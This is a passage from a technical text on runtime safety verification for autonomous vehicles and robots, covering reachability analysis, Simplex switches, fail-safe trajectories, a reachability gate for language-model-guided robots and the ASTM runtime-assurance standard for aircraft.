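A robot can reduce these unnecessary switches with reachability analysis, which calculates a set containing every state that a machine could reach within some period. Bak, Johnson and colleagues proposed doing this during operation in *Real-time reachability for verified simplex design* (2014). *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) describes real-time reachability as combining a precomputed set with an online calculation. The decision module can then accept a state outside the precomputed set if it can show that the safety controller would bring the machine into that set without an accident.

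Researchers have disagreed about whether reachability analysis is fast enough to use during operation. The 2019 paper describes it as too slow when the state space is large, and instead uses a decision module trained by reinforcement learning. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022), a vehicle calculates its reachable set during operation, but only over short horizons. It switches to a collision-avoiding controller if that set overlaps an obstacle or another vehicle's reachable set.

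Verification time depends heavily on how precise the answer has to be. *Fully-Automated Verification of Linear Systems Using Inner- and Outer-Approximations of Reachable Sets* (2022) reports 64 seconds to prove that one planned trajectory was safe in a traffic scene with six other vehicles. The algorithm had to refine its error bound twice and rule out contact with 170 regions, each covering a tenth of a second. That is acceptable before deployment but too slow for a car in traffic.

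An anytime algorithm avoids this problem by producing a rough answer quickly and improving it for as long as time allows. In *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, Gruber and Althoff use one to predict where other road users could be. Their simplest model lets a road user change speed and direction instantly, up to a maximum speed. A more detailed model limits acceleration, and another keeps vehicles in their lanes.

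Suppose a cyclist is riding at 4 metres per second on a road with a limit of 14. Under the simplest model, the cyclist could get up to 23.8 metres away in any direction in 1.7 seconds. With an assumed maximum acceleration of 2 m/s², the forward distance is at most 9.7 metres. If the car's planned path stays outside the larger area, the check can stop there. Otherwise, the program tries the next model and keeps only the places that all the models so far allow. Provided the assumptions hold, each area contains everywhere the cyclist could be, so running out of time can make the car too cautious but can't cause an unsafe plan to pass.

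Gruber and Althoff also save time by reusing old predictions. Their example divides the next 1.7 seconds into 17 intervals. One step later, the earlier predictions for 16 of them are still valid, because new information can only shrink the predicted areas, so the program has to calculate only the last interval. It must discard the old results if a road user breaks one of the assumptions, for example by exceeding the speed limit, so the calculation takes longer when somebody is driving dangerously. The calculation time also depends on the number of road users, which can rise from a few to more than 100 at a busy junction.

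### Fail-safe trajectories for cars

Online verification of cars applies the rule of finishing the last verified plan. Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, let the car carry out only verified trajectories, which it produces as follows:

1. An ordinary planner proposes a trajectory, based on what other road users will most likely do.
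2. A prediction program calculates every place that each of them could reach while obeying traffic rules.
3. The program finds the last point on the trajectory from which the car can still avoid all those places.
4. From that point, it plans a fail-safe trajectory to a state in which the car can remain safe indefinitely, such as a standstill in a permitted area.
5. If all this succeeds, the car may drive the trajectory up to that point, with the fail-safe trajectory attached.

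While driving, the car tries to verify the next trajectory. If it can't do so in time, it follows the fail-safe trajectory it already has. Gruber and Althoff use the same rule when a check fails.

This also solves a problem with cautious predictions. The area another car could reach grows so fast that checking the whole trajectory would often reject ordinary driving. Pek and Althoff verify only the beginning of the trajectory and a fallback from it, so the car can start a manoeuvre and verify the rest once it is clearer what the other cars are doing.

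To find a fail-safe trajectory, they simplify the car's motion into a convex optimisation problem, which a solver can handle quickly without getting stuck on a poor solution. The simplification treats steering and speed separately. In complicated situations it can produce trajectories that no car could drive, so they keep to simple evasive manoeuvres. They call the method real-time capable and say that earlier methods were too slow for planners that produce 20 or more plans a second, which leaves at most 50 milliseconds per plan.

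Pek and Althoff tested the method on a BMW 7 Series, including with random steering and acceleration commands in place of a sensible plan. Random commands are a good test of the safety layer because they check whether it works without a good planner. They also measured how often the method would intervene in recorded urban traffic, and concluded that it could greatly reduce accidents without making the car overly cautious. Because recorded drivers can't react to the car, this part of the evidence doesn't show how people would respond to its interventions.

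Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, call the guarantee legal safety, meaning that the car never causes an accident as long as other road users behave within the traffic rules. A speeding driver could still run into it. Pek and Althoff's prediction adapts to road users who break the rules, but the car first has to notice the violation. They also assume that the car detects every obstacle as soon as it comes into view. Althoff and Dolan (2014), in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, tested their method on an automated vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University and likewise guaranteed safety only for the uncertainties and behaviours included in their model.

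*Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) builds the fail-safe trajectory into the decision logic. The car chooses among separate behaviours, each of which must supply a planned trajectory and a fail-safe one. A verifier checks the fail-safe trajectory against everywhere other road users could be in the worst case, so the car always has an alternative if a behaviour is unverified.

### A reachability gate for two robots

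*Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis* (Dwedar, Hafez and colleagues, 2026) applies a reachability check to robots guided by language models. A four-legged robot with a camera shares what it sees with a small robot car that has none. On a central server, a vision-language model describes the scene and a language model suggests an action such as "proceed" or "hold". A reachability program then calculates where each robot could be over the next 1.5 seconds. It allows a command only if the robot stays away from obstacles and inside a corridor of known free floor, and if the two robots can't collide.

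Each command expires after 1.5 seconds in a clear scene, or 2 seconds when a person is present. If a command arrives later than that, the robot ignores it and holds its position. This stop rule suits robots that moved at an average of 9 centimetres per second.

The paper allows 1,200 milliseconds for the whole process: 750 for the vision-language model, 300 for the language model, 100 for reachability and 50 for everything else. Dwedar and colleagues say they derived this design budget from the known characteristics of their equipment and have not yet measured the actual times. The trials recorded 30 decision cycles a second for 65.1 seconds, or 1,953 in all. At 1,200 milliseconds each, only about 54 complete passes would fit into that time one after another, so if the budget is realistic, most cycles must have reused earlier model output.

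The check withheld motion in 60.2 percent of the cycles. It approved motion in 56.4 percent of cycles in an office with a clear path and in none at the top of a staircase. The figures show how much the check reduced availability in these scenes, but not how many accidents it prevented, because Dwedar and colleagues planned a comparison without the check but didn't carry it out.

A two-second delay is also long when a person is nearby. In that time, a robot moving at the top recorded speed of about 1 metre per second could travel 2 metres under an old command, and a person walking at 1.5 metres per second could move 3 metres. The nearest person in the trials was 51 centimetres away. The program enlarges each obstacle by a safety margin. The formula for this margin includes the distance the robot travels during the delay but has no separate term for the distance the person walks.

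### Rich reasoning or a small switch

Qu and Veres want a robot to reason extensively on board, because perception is often wrong and engineers can't correct a false belief before deployment. They describe an unmanned vehicle that hits an obstacle because it mistakenly believes any way around would do more damage. A Simplex switch might stop this vehicle but wouldn't reveal the mistaken belief, whereas a counterexample could.

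Their case is strongest when no simple action is safe. If a glass is rolling towards the edge of a table, freezing would let it fall and break, and reaching out blindly might hit somebody's hand. If the glass is a metre from the edge and moving at half a metre per second, the robot has two seconds. If its arm needs one second to get there, one second remains for another look and another check.

Simplex designers want a small switch they can verify beforehand. The switch in the wall example does the same few calculations in every interval, so engineers can prove a maximum time for it on a suitable processor. They can replace the complex controller, even with a neural network, without repeating that proof. Extensive reasoning has no such limit in general, as the rule set that counts to a billion shows. But someone has to find a safety controller that works in every state the robot will be in.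 The switch also doesn't help the robot avoid the same trouble next time, so the robot might repeatedly drive up to the same obstacle and brake.

A robot can use both designs if the extensive reasoning doesn't have to meet the deadline. With 10 metres free, the robot in the wall example has 4.5 seconds to reason before it must brake, which is enough even for a three-second check. With 3 metres free, that check would finish too late, so the switch would stop the robot first. The reasoning must not slow down the switch, so the switch needs guaranteed processor time or its own processor. The Simplex designers have the better argument about preventing collisions, because a late counterexample can't stop the robot in time, and Qu and Veres have the better one about how to use the time before the switching point.

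### What a pass guarantees

A pass means that the plan is safe if the robot's beliefs are right, the model includes everything that can happen, and the robot carries out the plan as modelled.

The robot's beliefs may be out of date. Suppose the robot is driving at 2 metres per second and its sensor reports a wall 1.3 metres away. With a total delay of 0.1 seconds, it needs 1.2 metres to stop, so the check passes. If the reading was already 0.3 seconds old, the wall is actually 0.7 metres away, and the robot hits it at about 1.4 metres per second. A faster check would not prevent this collision. The program has to track the age of every reading and include it in the delay. Dwedar and colleagues' server discards data if the timestamps of the camera and the robots' other sensors are too far apart.

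The model may also be wrong. If the floor is wet and the robot can only brake at 1 m/s², it needs 2.2 metres to stop instead of 1.2. Engineers can allow for this by assuming the weakest braking they expect, but the robot will then drive more slowly or stop more often. It is harder to allow for something missing from the model. At the top of the stairs, Dwedar and colleagues' program had no obstacle to detect. A check for obstacles alone would have approved driving towards the stairs in all 361 cycles, and only the requirement to stay on known free floor kept the robot from doing so.

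If the planner and the checker rely on the same sensor, they can make the same mistake. For example, a lidar beam may pass straight through a glass door, so the planner treats the doorway as open and the checker detects no obstacle. In Dwedar and colleagues' system, the suggested action and the safety check both depend on the same description of the scene by the vision-language model. If that description leaves out a person, neither the action nor the check will account for them. Checking the same data more thoroughly wouldn't reveal the error, but an independent sensor might, even one as simple as a bumper.

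Qu and Veres require an action to pass under every combination of undecided readings. This protects against uncertainty the robot has detected, but not against a false reading it treats as certain. Simplex has a similar gap. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* points out that the original design protects the machine only against faults in the complex controller. If the operating system freezes, a decision module running on the same computer freezes too.

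### The runtime-assurance standard for aircraft

Aviation has a standard for systems of this kind, ASTM International's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21). ASTM published the first edition in 2017 and lists the 2021 edition as active. ASTM wrote it with unmanned aircraft in mind, though it may also apply to manned ones. It uses the term "complex function" for any component not developed to accepted aviation standards, such as a neural network or an off-the-shelf autopilot.

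The design extends Simplex. A safety monitor watches the complex function, the aircraft or both, and a switch hands control to a recovery function when necessary. The design also has an input manager, which checks incoming data for impossible values and compares independent measurements. This deals with some of the sensor faults that would otherwise mislead the monitor. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, who helped revise the standard, engineers must develop all these components as rigorously as the complex function's task would normally require. The recovery function may perform less well, but it must be safe wherever the complex function operates.

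Several requirements in the standard concern timing:

- The designer must quantify every delay from the sensor input to the end of the recovery. In the wall example, that includes the braking as well as the check.
- The recovery function's output must be available at the moment the monitor selects it. An aircraft can't begin to plan its escape after the deadline has passed.
- The monitor must act at a threshold inside the actual safety limits, early enough for the recovery to keep the aircraft within them.

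The time available depends on the aircraft and the danger, so the standard doesn't prescribe a single maximum delay. The designer has to calculate the limit, write it into the system's specification and verify it.

Designers also have to determine the protection's coverage, the standard's term for where it works. A situation is covered only if a monitor can detect the problem and a recovery function can deal with it. For example, if a monitor works between 50 and 400 metres above the ground and the recovery manoeuvre needs at least 100 metres, the coverage is 100 to 400 metres. The aircraft may use the complex function only within that range.

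ASTM illustrates the design with a system for avoiding collisions with the ground. The US Air Force has installed a version of it in its F-16s. The pilot takes the place of the complex function, because even a licensed pilot can become disoriented or lose consciousness. The system leaves the pilot in control until a crash is imminent, then flies a recovery manoeuvre and returns control once the aircraft is heading clear of the terrain.
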